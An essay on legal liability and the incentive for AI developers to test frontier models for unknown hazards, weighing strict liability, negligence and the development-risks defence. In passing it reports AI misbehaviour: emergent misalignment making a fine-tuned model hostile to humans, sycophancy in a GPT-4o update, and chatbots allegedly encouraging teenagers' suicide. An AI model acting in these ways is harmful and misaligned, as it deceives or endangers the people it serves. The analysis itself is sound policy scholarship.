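Besides the developer, the possible deciders are the deployer, the user, the insurer and the regulator. They differ in what they can see, understand and change, and in their reasons to act.

| Party | Access | Expertise | Power to change the model | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data and logs | High, especially on its own model | Full until it releases the weights | Sales and reputation, plus damages if liable |
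| Deployer | Its own use of the model | High in its own business, usually lower on AI | Can add safeguards or stop using it | Customers, plus damages if liable |
| User | Its own conversations | Usually low | None, but can use it differently | Strong for harm to itself, weak for harm to others |
| Insurer | What the policyholder shows it | High on pricing familiar losses | None, but can set conditions | Strong up to the limit of the policy |
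| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Depends on whom it can hire | None directly, but can order changes or a ban | Public duty and fear of blame |

The user is the easiest candidate to rule out. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue looks for the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider, because making somebody pay is pointless if the prospect of paying won't change what they do. Logue thinks consumers are systematically undeterrable, partly because of cognitive biases, and would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI systems. Still, some accidents depend mostly on an unusual use that the developer could hardly anticipate. Calabresi and Hirschoff would not make a lawnmower manufacturer pay when somebody drives the mower along the pavement.

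An insurer has a good motive but relies on its customer for both information and action, so it is better seen as a party that can push the developer to investigate than as a decider. Insurance also has its own cost. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the usual case for strict liability ignores how much more expensive it would become to compensate people through insurance.

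That leaves the developer, the deployer and the regulator. The deployer is a strong candidate for hazards that come from one particular use, such as connecting a model to a hospital's drug dispensers. For hazards in the model itself, the developer has the most access to the model and the most power to change it. Its advantage in access depends partly on the law, because a statute could give officials the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR. The power to change the model is harder to transfer, because a regulator that orders a fix still needs the developer's engineers to make it.

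Both the developer and the regulator have flawed motives. The developer profits from releasing a model and, without liability, bears only part of the harm. The regulator neither collects the profits nor pays the damages, so it may be too lenient towards an important company, or too strict because people notice accidents more than they notice useful products that never appeared. Liability can directly improve the developer's motive, but it can't do much for the regulator's, since taxpayers would pay any damages.

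### Can the test choose between a firm and the state?

Calabresi and Hirschoff designed their test for a court that must leave a loss with either the injurer or the victim and cannot assign it to the state. Using the test to show that developers should pay instead of users is therefore straightforward, but using it to show that liability is better than licensing requires an extra step.

It is reasonable to ask whether an agency would weigh the costs better than a firm, since Calabresi's imaginary bribe could go to anyone, including an official. But the test works by making the decider bear the loss, and an agency can take over the decision without bearing it. We can use the test to decide which party should investigate, but not whether a threat of damages or a direct order is the better way to get the investigation done.

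Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that an order can work better than liability even between private parties. In their model, either of two people could prevent an accident, but neither knows what precautions cost the other, so they can't tell which of them a court will blame. If one takes care, an accident becomes less likely, so both are less likely to be held liable. Each therefore has a reason to rely on the other's care, and together they take too little. Fines avoid this problem because a person who breaks a safety rule pays even if no accident follows.

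Developers and deployers could easily fail in the same way, each assuming that the other has tested for a hazard. But they can set out their duties in a contract, whereas the people in the model are mostly strangers with no time to talk, such as the crews of two barges. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator, free of problems such as capture by private interests. Fines need a specific rule to enforce, so they don't help when nobody knows about the hazard.

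### Ability and willingness

A firm that can learn about a hazard may not want to. OpenAI, for example, could have tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy but didn't. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society relies heavily on them to discover. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

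Defenders of the best-decider test can answer that it is meant to identify the party whose behaviour is most worth changing, not to describe how firms behave without liability. The duty to pay is supposed to change that behaviour. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa mention a similar suggestion by Calabresi and Alvin Klevorick, that judging injurers with information that emerged only later might encourage technological advances. Whether this works depends on the details of the liability rule, not only on who is the best decider, because a developer may be the best placed to investigate and still find it cheaper to stay ignorant.

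### Rizzo's case for not asking

Mario Rizzo, an economist at New York University, rejected the search for the cheapest cost avoider altogether. In *Law Amid Flux* (1980), he argued that courts don't know enough to work out which legal outcome is efficient. Boettke (2025), in *Economics in a world amid flux*, quotes his three reasons: the uncertainties of technological change, the ambiguities of foreseeability and the lack of a single objective measure of social cost. Rizzo thought an efficient tort law would be possible in an unchanging world, but unnecessary there.

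These difficulties can arise even in an ordinary accident. Anderson, in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, asks why Hand considered only the cost of a watchman when he judged the sinking of the barge. Somebody could also have designed barges that don't leak after a collision, or the tanker could have moved out of the way. Economic theory has no rule for which of these possibilities a court should consider, and the choice determines who looks like the cheapest cost avoider. With AI models, the list of possible precautions is longer and changes every few months.

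Rizzo's solution was strict liability, which he recommended for its simplicity. In *Rules Versus Cost-Benefit Analysis in the Common Law* (1985), he endorsed a system devised by the legal scholar Richard Epstein. Victims make their case by showing that the injurer harmed them in one of four ways:

- A hit B.
- A frightened B.
- A compelled C to hit B.
- A created a dangerous condition that resulted in harm to B.

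The injurer has a few simple defences, such as that the victim was trespassing. If a crane falls on a trespasser, the trespasser gets no compensation, even if the landowner could have prevented the accident more cheaply than the trespasser could.

This system also avoids the question of foreseeability. Rizzo uses the American case of *Palsgraf v. Long Island Rail Road* (1928) to illustrate the trouble with that question. Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package, which contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales at the far end of the platform, and they injured Mrs Palsgraf. The judge, Benjamin Cardozo, found no negligence towards her because injury to someone in her position had been so unlikely. Rizzo objects that a court can no longer give people a general rule to follow if it weighs each harm separately in this way.

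Rizzo's approach and the best-decider approach will often both make an AI developer strictly liable, but for different reasons. Calabresi and Hirschoff need a court to judge who was better at weighing costs, while Rizzo wants the court to ask only who caused the harm. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his 1980 article, he expected this to make the outcome of disputes more predictable, which would lead to fewer lawsuits and more settlements. He did not think it would necessarily make more people liable.

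The promised certainty seems doubtful for AI. If a developer trains a model, a customer fine-tunes it, and a third company connects it to a payment system, each has arguably helped to create the dangerous condition, and the four patterns provide no rule for dividing the loss among them. Rizzo's rule would work well for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where Anthropic both made the model and ran it, but many cases will be less clear. Also, if nobody can know which outcome is efficient, as Rizzo argues, supporters of strict liability can't claim that it produces the right amount of safety testing.

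There is a middle course between Rizzo's position and a fresh inquiry in every lawsuit. Boettke reports that when Rizzo sent a draft of his article to the economist James Buchanan in 1979, Buchanan agreed with its main point but pressed him on the difference between deciding particular cases and deciding what the law should be. A legislature could decide once which party is generally best placed to investigate frontier models and write that into a fixed rule. The rule would sometimes pick the wrong party, but firms would know in advance who had to pay, and courts wouldn't need to estimate anyone's costs.

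### The Best Algorithmic Risk Governor

In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) argues that courts dealing with AI tend to blame the person closest to the injury, such as a doctor, a driver or a loan officer. In Segal's view, that person looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the system behind the mistake. Segal would instead concentrate liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and govern the risks of a system at scale.

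Segal's paper departs less from earlier work than its title suggests. It builds explicitly on Calabresi and Hirschoff, and a doctor who can't alter a model would already do badly on their test. Segal's useful addition is a set of markers that a court could check, including control over the training data, the model's architecture and the infrastructure that monitors the system, and the ability to observe risks across a whole population. Segal applies them to medical AI, self-driving cars and automated credit decisions.

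The population marker makes good sense in those fields because the harms are familiar and frequent enough to count. A doctor who sees one wrong diagnosis can't tell whether it was a fluke, but a company with records of a million diagnoses may notice that its system keeps failing on one group of patients.

It is less helpful for a hazard that nobody has observed. Before release, a company has no population to study, and afterwards it has to know roughly what to count. Wide use can still reveal problems that start small and happen often, such as the sycophancy of OpenAI's update. But it might give no warning of a hazard like the one in the invented model, which does $2bn of harm in a single event.

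The markers of control work better, because a court can check who controls the training data or the architecture without knowing what the hazard will be. But even these markers can identify more than one party. In the emergent misalignment experiments, OpenAI controlled the original model and the fine-tuning service, while Betley and colleagues supplied the training examples. OpenAI still seems the better choice, since it could check every model its customers fine-tuned, which no single customer could do. But it would have had little idea what to check for until the researchers published their findings.

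## Whether liability for unforeseeable harm makes developers investigate

Liability gives a developer a reason to study its model only if finding a hazard early saves the developer money. The saving depends on whether the developer must pay for harm it didn't foresee, or only for harm it knew about or should have discovered.

### What a search is worth

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) analysed firms that don't know how dangerous their own activity is. Such a firm can take moderate care, which suits an activity of average danger, or it can pay for research first and then adjust its care to the findings. Faure, Visscher and Weber explain in *Liability for Unknown Risks* that research has two possible benefits. A firm that learns its activity is dangerous takes more care and prevents accidents, while one that learns its activity is safe stops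 paying for precautions it doesn't need.

Let d be the probability that the activity is dangerous. Let D and S be the total cost of care and accidents when the activity is dangerous or safe, for a given level of care. Then research is worth

d × [D(moderate) − D(high)] + (1 − d) × [S(moderate) − S(low)]

and society gains whenever this exceeds what the research costs.

In the invented model, testing helps only by finding danger, because the developer has no existing precautions to drop. Suppose p is 5%, the developer will release the model either way, and it can't fix the hazard until tests find it. Without tests, the expected harm is 5% of $2bn, or $100m. Testing costs $30m. There is a 3% chance that the tests find the hazard and the developer pays $100m to fix it, which adds $3m on average. There is a 2% chance that the hazard exists but the tests miss it, which adds $40m of expected harm.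 The total with tests is $73m, so testing saves $27m on average.

By the same arithmetic, testing is worthwhile for any p above about 2.6%. Each hazard found saves $1.9bn, the harm minus the cost of the fix, so the tests pay for themselves when 0.6 × p × $1,900m is more than $30m.

### What the developer knew and what it should have found out

Shavell found that strict liability leads a firm to do the right amount of research, as long as it can pay for the harm. The firm bears the cost of its research, its precautions and every accident, so research that saves society money saves the firm the same amount. Negligence can work too, but only if courts judge the firm by what it should have found out rather than by what it knew. Otherwise, the firm may do too little research.

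These are the developer's expected costs in the invented model when p is 5%:

| Rule | Without tests ($m) | With tests ($m) | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100 | 73 | Yes |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew | 0 | 33 | No |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have found out | 60 or 100 | 33 | Yes |

In the middle row, the untested developer pays nothing, because it knew of no particular defect to fix and releasing a $400m model with expected harm of $100m looks reasonable. Testing would cost it $30m, plus an average of $3m for the fix it would have to make if it found a defect. Not testing therefore saves the developer $33m but leaves society $27m worse off. Sarel describes an AI developer in this position that declines to buy a bug-detection tool so that nobody can later ask why it didn't fix the bugs.

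A firm judged by its actual knowledge still has some reason to investigate, but only to learn whether its activity is safer than it thought, because it could then spend less on precautions. A developer whose model refuses all questions about viruses might pay for a study showing that the model could safely answer most of them. The developer would have much less reason to study dangers that it currently does nothing about.

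In the bottom row, the court decides that a reasonable developer would have run the tests. A developer that skipped them is then liable, but one that ran them is not, even if they missed the hazard. When the developer has run the tests, victims bear the remaining $40m of expected harm. How much a developer pays after skipping the tests depends on whether the court also charges it for hazards that they would have missed.

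*Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997) explains the narrower approach with a stadium fence that should be ten feet high but is only nine. The owner should pay only for harm from balls that cross between nine and ten feet, because a proper fence would not have stopped the higher ones. For the invented model, this approach gives a developer that skips testing an expected liability of $60m. Testing then saves the developer $27m, the same amount it saves society. AI may suit this approach unusually well, because someone can often run the omitted tests on a saved copy of the model after the accident.

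A court that asks what the developer should have found out needs only a rough estimate of p. If one expert put p at 5% and another at 50%, both would agree that the developer should have tested, because both figures are above 2.6%. The court has a problem only when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer this question, but the developer still does. If an optimistic developer puts p at 1%, it expects the tests to prevent $12m of harm and cost more than $30m. It won't run them, even though it will have to pay for any harm that occurs and outsiders may think p is far higher.

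### Who gets the benefit of research

Sarel notes that this analysis assumes only one injurer can acquire the relevant information. That assumption fits frontier AI poorly, because several developers build similar models. Suppose five developers could each save $27m by running the tests, but someone first has to spend $60m inventing them. The tests would be worth $135m to the five together, yet none would pay $60m alone to save $27m. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to wait for a competitor to publish the method.

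A regulator could do such research once and share the results with every firm, which Faure and colleagues count as an advantage of regulation. They are less confident that an agency would notice a completely new risk, because firms are closer to their own production. They quote an earlier study by Jörg Finsinger and Jürgen Simon, which concluded that firms had historically been the first to collect hints of such dangers. These points are compatible, since the state could pay to develop testing methods that no single developer would fund, and liability could give each developer a reason to use them.

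Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to investigate how dangerous its activity is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, studied firms that dislike risk and can buy insurance. A firm that does not know its own risk can insure at a premium that reflects the average danger. If it investigates, it may learn that it is a worse risk than average, and its premium will rise. Information helps the firm choose precautions, but Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this benefit can be too small to make up for the uncertainty about its premium. The firm might then refuse the information even if it were free, under either strict liability or negligence.

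### Judging with hindsight

By the time a case reaches trial, everybody knows about the hazard. A court can try to set that knowledge aside, or it can judge the firm by it. Calabresi and Klevorick (1985) compared the two approaches in *Four Tests for Liability in Torts*. They thought that judging firms by hindsight could lead them to take too much care or too little, because no firm can be sure what people will know by the time of the trial. A firm may take too much care because doing so may let it escape liability altogether, which benefits the firm more than preventing the accidents benefits society. John Calfee and Richard Craswell pointed out that later evidence can also show an activity to have been safer than people thought, so some firms may gamble on taking less care.

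In the invented model, a court using hindsight will always think that the developer should have tested, because it knows that the hazard was there and that $30m would have bought a 60% chance of preventing $2bn of harm. Suppose the court charges a developer that didn't test for the whole harm and excuses any developer that did. If p was really 2%, the developer expects to pay $40m without tests and $31.2m with them, so it tests. But the tests prevent only $24m of expected harm, which is less than they cost. Under this rule the developer tests whenever p is above about 1.5%, although testing is worth its cost only when p is above about 2.6%.

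In the model, this extra testing is modestly wasteful, but the model assumes that only the developer learns from the tests. If other developers can use the results, or if firms tend to underestimate p, a rule that encourages somewhat more testing than the model's optimum may do better than one that matches it.

*Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) uses the asbestos lawsuits as its main example of courts relying on information that people acquired only after a product had been in use. According to Faure and colleagues, Ben-Shahar argued that a firm may have reason to do research even if courts ignore hindsight, because it might discover that its product is safer than it believed. If it discovers that the product is less safe, it may try to keep the finding secret. Shavell assumes instead that such a firm has to take more care. The difference matters a great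 deal for AI, where the firm that runs a test is often the only one to see the result.

Ben-Shahar (2005) found a further problem, which is that American liability law discourages manufacturers from learning more about products already in use. The paper's opening example is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The Wall Street Journal expected the withdrawal to bring many lawsuits. A manufacturer can't undo the harm from pills that patients have already taken, so what it learns may help the people suing it more than it helps the company. An AI developer has the same problem with past harm, but if it runs the model on its own computers, it can change the model for every user at once. Late discoveries are therefore more useful to it than to a drug manufacturer, provided that most of the harm is still to come.

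### When the developer puts p at zero

All these calculations assume that the developer has the hazard in mind. A developer that has never thought of it behaves as though p were zero. It expects the $30m tests to save nothing, so no liability rule will make it search for that hazard. According to Ben-Shahar's encyclopedia entry on causation, Calabresi was the first to state this explicitly, in 1975. Calabresi saw no sense in threatening people with liability for a harm they gave no chance of happening, and Ben-Shahar adds that it is not meaningful to call such people the least-cost avoider.

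According to Faure and colleagues, Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, two German scholars of law and economics, argue that liability for a risk unknown to science can't improve a firm's precautions and can only frighten the firm into abandoning the activity. They oppose such liability but acknowledge that it can give firms a reason to find out whether a seemingly harmless activity is dangerous. That concession greatly weakens their objection, because a firm's ignorance depends partly on how much it has investigated.

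People can also expect surprises without being able to list them. In Ben-Shahar's example, a person who hands a loaded gun to a child can't foresee everything that might go wrong but knows that a lot might, so liability gives them a reason not to do it. Similarly, a developer can buy security software, a precaution Sarel mentions, to keep hackers out without knowing what a particular hacker would do.

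Suppose the developer in the invented model thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious hazard that isn't on its list, again with $2bn of harm and a $100m fix. Inviting outsiders to experiment freely with its AI model would have a one-in-ten chance of finding the hazard if it exists. A strictly liable developer would pay up to $9.5m for the experiments (0.1 × 5% × the $1,900m saved by fixing the hazard), while a developer liable only for foreseeable harm would pay nothing. Nobody could estimate either probability with much confidence, but strict liability at least gives the developer a reason to try.

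Ben-Shahar would replace the excuse that a harm was unforeseeable with "expensive foreseeability", under which a firm would escape liability only if anticipating the risk would have cost too much. A court applying Hand's formula would add the cost of foresight to the cost of the precaution. This makes sense for the $30m tests, because their price is known.

It is much harder to apply to emergent misalignment, in which training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile to humans. The experiment that revealed this was cheap, so the hazard looks cheap to find if you already know which experiment to run. Without that knowledge, somebody would have had to pay for many other odd experiments that found nothing. A court would have to estimate how many, and I can't see what evidence it would use.

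### The development-risks defence

Under the development-risks defence, a producer avoids liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. When legislators or judges allow this defence, victims rather than producers bear the losses from undiscovered hazards, and producers gain less by discovering them.

American lawyers usually call this the "state of the art" issue. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them, and the manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defence. One of its reasons was that an industry's knowledge depends partly on how much it spends on safety research, so making manufacturers pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to spend more. Shavell modelled a similar argument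 ten years later.

Galligan (1991), in *Strict Liability in Action*, shows how such a rule changes Hand's formula. Many courts that claimed to apply strict liability were really applying negligence while presuming that the manufacturer knew of the risk. Galligan writes the test as

B − B_K < P × L

where B_K is the cost of discovering the risk, which no longer counts in the manufacturer's favour. With the invented model, the court would ask whether someone who knew of the hazard would have released the model without the $100m fix. Nobody sensible would, since the hazard does $2bn of harm. The developer therefore pays whether or not the tests were worth running, and even if it ran them and they missed the hazard. Its reasons to test are the same as under strict liability.

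Within two years, the New Jersey court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about a drug that discoloured children's teeth. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) list *Beshada* among several expansions of liability that state courts have since pulled back from, "perhaps justifiably".

California's Supreme Court sided with manufacturers on this point in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), another asbestos case. It allowed them to present evidence about the state of the art, and required victims to show that the risk was "known or knowable" given the best science available. The court maintained that this was still strict liability, because a manufacturer would have to warn of a risk known to science even if its own tests had suggested otherwise. Galligan thought that this difference would change the outcome of very few cases,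 and that the court had largely eliminated the distinction between strict liability and negligence.

Henderson (2016) welcomes the American position because it protects innovating firms from potentially ruinous liability for unknowable risks. Peter Huber warned in 1985 of a real danger, that such liability might lead a manufacturer to keep selling an old product with familiar risks instead of a safer new one with unknown risks. Faure and colleagues cite the American swine flu vaccine, which manufacturers would sell only after the federal government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuits. They suggest caution about liability for unknown risks when a product is especially valuable to society, and raise the possibility that the state should bear some of the cost.

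The vaccine solution compensated people for the harm, but it gave manufacturers no additional reason to look for side effects. If a government did the same for AI developers, it would need another way to get research into unknown hazards done.

### The European version

European law makes producers strictly liable for defective products but allows the development-risks defence. The 1985 Product Liability Directive let each member state remove the defence. Faure and colleagues report that only Luxembourg and Finland did so for all products, while Spain removed it for food and medicines and France for products derived from the human body.

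Member states must write Directive 2024/2853 into national law by 9 December 2026, and it replaces the old rules for products marketed after that date. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so the directive could leave much of the harm from a large AI accident uncovered.

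The new directive keeps the defence. Member states can keep their existing exceptions to it if they notify the European Commission by the same deadline. They can create new exceptions only for specific categories of products, and must show that each one serves the public interest and is proportionate. A country that wanted frontier developers to pay for undiscoverable hazards would therefore have to justify singling out AI models.

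Under the directive, a developer can't use the defence just by proving that it didn't know about a danger, because courts look at the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, wherever it came from. This gives developers good reason to read other people's research. A developer couldn't use the defence for a danger like sycophancy, which researchers had already measured.

It is less clear whether the defence covers hazards that nobody has found but that existing methods could find. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, anyone with access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service could have discovered emergent misalignment. One could argue that the defence should fail because the discovery was already scientifically possible, or that it should succeed because the state of knowledge includes having some reason to try the experiment, and nobody had one. The stricter interpretation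 would encourage developers to explore more widely. It also seems closer to the wording, under which the defence depends on whether anyone *could* have discovered the defect.

Neither interpretation matches the economic test. Faure and colleagues would accept the defence only where further research would have cost more than it was worth. In the invented model, the defence would fail when p is 5% and succeed when p is 1%. The directive contains no comparison of research costs and benefits. A developer might therefore lose the defence because an existing test could have found the hazard, even if the test was too expensive to justify, or keep it because discovery required a new method, even if that method would have cost little to invent.

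The directive does improve the incentive to keep looking for hazards after release, because the relevant knowledge includes what becomes available while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that continues to run and update its model therefore can't rely only on what scientists knew on the release date. This partly addresses Ben-Shahar's concern about products already in use.

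### Weil and Ramakrishnan on unpredictable models

Two American scholars disagree about whether negligence can deal with models whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil points out that negligence gives careful drivers too little reason to choose a lighter car or make fewer journeys. Weil compares strict liability to a carbon tax, because under both, people pay for the harm they cause and can decide for themselves whether the activity is worth it.

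Weil thinks the problem is worse for frontier AI. Developers don't know how to make a model behave safely in every situation, so a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that causes a disaster. A victim suing for negligence would normally have to identify something the developer should have done differently. Weil argues that if no precaution could have prevented the behaviour, the claim would fail.

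In a 2026 defence of negligence, Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. The victim doesn't have to find a missing safeguard if the developer knew that the model might do serious harm in ways the developer could neither predict nor prevent, because the developer could have chosen not to release it.

This is a good reply, as the invented model shows. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 50%, and the tests find nothing. The chance of a hazard is still about 29%, so releasing a model worth $400m would cause expected harm of about $570m. A court could find the release unreasonable even though the developer had run every available test. Under strict liability, the developer would also decide against release, because it would expect to pay more in damages than the model is worth.

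The two approaches differ when the release is reasonable. If p starts at 5%, a clean test reduces it to about 2%, leaving expected harm of about $41m, and a careful developer should release the model. If the hazard then appears, victims bear the harm under negligence, while the developer pays for it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to look for a better test that might find what the first one missed, whereas negligence does so only if a court would have expected that test too.

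Ramakrishnan's main argument for accepting this is that AI models can benefit people who never pay the developer. Suppose no tests exist and p is 25%, so the expected harm is $500m. A strictly liable developer would abandon a model worth $400m to it. If the model would also bring $200m of benefits to other people, abandoning it would lose society $100m. A court applying negligence could count those benefits, but it would have to estimate both them and p, and a developer defending a lawsuit would have an incentive to exaggerate the benefits.

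Carelessness is also hard to prove, because a victim may know that a model did something terrible but nothing about how the developer trained it. Ramakrishnan would borrow a malfunction doctrine from products liability. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model acted much as a criminal would, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. The developer would have a strong reason to show the jury what it had done to find problems before release.

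A negligence rule could encourage a lot of research, though mainly the kind a jury would recognize as careful, such as standard evaluations, outside testing and gradual release. An unusual experiment that finds nothing is unlikely to help the developer in court. Under the strict liability Weil proposes, the developer saves money by preventing harm and doesn't have to persuade a jury that its methods were reasonable, so the value of an unusual experiment depends on what it can be expected to find. This makes strict liability somewhat better suited to hazards that nobody has described. Its advantage is small if the developer gives little thought to such hazards, and it depends on the developer being willing to record and act on what it finds.

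## What lawsuits reveal and what fear of them hides

Lawsuits can make knowledge of a hazard public after somebody gets hurt. But fear of lawsuits can stop a developer from gathering that knowledge, because records of a model's dangers make the developer easier to sue, even though they also help it fix the model.

### How C8 came to light

For decades, DuPont released a toxic chemical, C8, into the air while making Teflon, without telling regulators or the public. Jacob and Shapira describe in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* how this became known. A farmer who lived next to DuPont's plant in West Virginia sued the company, and his suit uncovered internal documents about C8 and its dangers. Journalists reported the story, and the US Environmental Protection Agency eventually intervened.

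A later suit by local residents led to a settlement under which DuPont paid for a health study of about 69,000 people. By 2012, a panel of epidemiologists had linked C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had hidden a good deal, but nobody had known all of this before. Lawsuits can therefore produce new knowledge as well as expose secrets, though in this case the full results came about 13 years after the farmer sued in 1999.

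Most suits follow the same order. The victim files a complaint, which is normally public but contains only allegations. During discovery, the next stage, each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Experts explain the evidence, and if the parties don't settle, a judge or jury decides. Other firms and regulators can then act on what they learn from the case.

### Where the information gets stuck

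Some victims never file a complaint because they don't know whom to sue. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model.

If a suit does go ahead, the most informative documents often stay secret. Claims Journal (2019) reports that defendants usually hand over nothing until the victim's lawyers accept a protective order limiting what those lawyers can reveal. Insurance Journal's *Reuters Report* (2019) covers an investigation of 55 very large American cases about products with millions of users. In nearly all of them, the victims' own lawyers had filed information under seal. In just a handful, judges let the parties seal evidence of possible danger, and the products went on to kill or seriously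 injure hundreds of thousands of people. Publicity could have warned regulators and consumers, though it wouldn't have prevented every injury.

Expert witnesses may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many people who understand frontier models used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Independent evaluators mostly depend on the developers' goodwill for access to models, so they have reason not to testify against the developers.

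Victims must also prove causation. If a developer skipped a test and its model did harm, a victim suing for negligence has to show that the test would have prevented the harm. Weil thinks this will often be difficult because nobody can trace what happens inside a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a woman developed a fatal lung disease after taking twice the maximum dose of a drug. Calabresi, by then a judge, held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning works less well for an unknown hazard, because nobody could have said beforehand which accident the missing test was supposed to prevent.

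Most cases settle, usually on confidential terms. The defendant will pay extra for silence, and the victim has little reason to refuse the money. A case that reaches judgment can take years or decades, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

Jacob and Shapira suggest releasing basic details of secretly settled cases once a set number of victims have sued over the same problem. If a fifth family sued the maker of a child's car seat, for example, the details of the first four cases would become public. They prefer this to banning secret settlements, because a ban might lead people to settle before they file anything. Releasing the details would help with harms that recur, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, but not with a hazard that does all its damage at once.

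### Does negligence teach the public more?

Jacob and Shapira mainly argue that negligence suits produce more useful information than strict liability suits. Under strict liability, a victim only has to show that the company's activity caused the harm. Under negligence, the lawyers also ask what the company knew and when, whether it could have prevented the harm, and how its precautions compared with those of its competitors. Customers, employees and regulators can use the answers to judge how the company is likely to behave in future.

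Jacob and Shapira cite a study of plane crashes by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney. An airline's share price fell significantly when the Wall Street Journal blamed the airline, for instance for poor maintenance, but not when it blamed something outside the airline's control, such as unexpected weather. Jacob and Shapira also use their theory to explain why some doctors' organizations have lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability, which would make doctors easier to sue successfully. Insurers pay most of the damages, but a doctor found negligent in court may lose patients.

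The contrast is less sharp in practice. Even under strict liability, a victim who wants punitive damages has to look for evidence of recklessness. Jacob and Shapira also describe their evidence on the benefits to reputation as only suggestive, and they expect the effect to be weaker when the victims aren't customers. For example, a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack has no subscription to cancel if it was never the developer's customer.

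Their theory is also limited for hazards unknown to everyone, because negligence suits mainly reveal information about the company, such as whether its managers ignored a warning. If nobody knew about the hazard, there was no warning to ignore, and the court might dismiss the case before anyone had worked out what the model did. Under strict liability, the parties would have to argue about what the model did, because the victim would win by proving that it caused the harm. Strict liability suits may therefore be better for learning about new hazards, though negligence suits are probably better for exposing careless companies.

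Ramakrishnan accepts that letting a case reach the jury on the model's malfunction alone has a drawback, because victims who don't have to prove carelessness will investigate less. But Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unfair to make someone with a good claim do extra work for the public's benefit, and expects victims to look for evidence of carelessness anyway because it leads to larger awards.

### Car recalls

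Some of the best evidence on what lawsuits reveal comes from car recalls. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) compared recalls that followed lawsuits with other recalls, and examined six cases, including General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags. *Litigation's Safety Role* (Center for Justice & Democracy, 2019), a summary by a group that campaigns for the right to sue, reports that recalls after litigation were four times larger on average, and that the great majority involved more dangerous defects than other recalls did.

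This comparison can't show that the lawsuits led to the recalls. A dangerous defect in a popular car injures more people, so you would expect both more lawsuits and a larger recall even if the lawyers discovered nothing. The six cases are more informative. Reynolds found that by questioning witnesses, hiring experts and examining parts, victims' lawyers had uncovered defects that manufacturers and regulators didn't know about or had underestimated.

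In other cases the manufacturer already knew about the hazard. Jacob and Shapira note that the problem with General Motors' ignition switches had been known for years. Lawsuits by the victims' families made it too prominent for the regulator to ignore.

Cars are also easier to investigate than frontier models. An engineer can buy the same car and take the switch apart, but for most leading models, only the developer has the weights and training data.

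### The chatbot suits

The first major test for AI is a series of lawsuits about chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California that August, the family of teenager Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself.

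The Raines allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Other families have made similar allegations. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit over a killing, filed in December 2025, the bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that the testing had been cut short. OpenAI replied to the Raines that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including state-of-the-art tests on mental health, and that the model had passed.

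The suits have so far revealed less than these allegations might suggest. The Washington Post had already reported the one-week testing schedule in July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued. Discovery could produce much more, but in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no trial will test the evidence in those cases. Ramakrishnan lists six later suits against OpenAI, including First County Bank's, that began in California in November and December 2025.

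The hazards in these cases were mostly known. OpenAI says it tested how GPT-4o dealt with users' mental health, so it had evidently considered the danger. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

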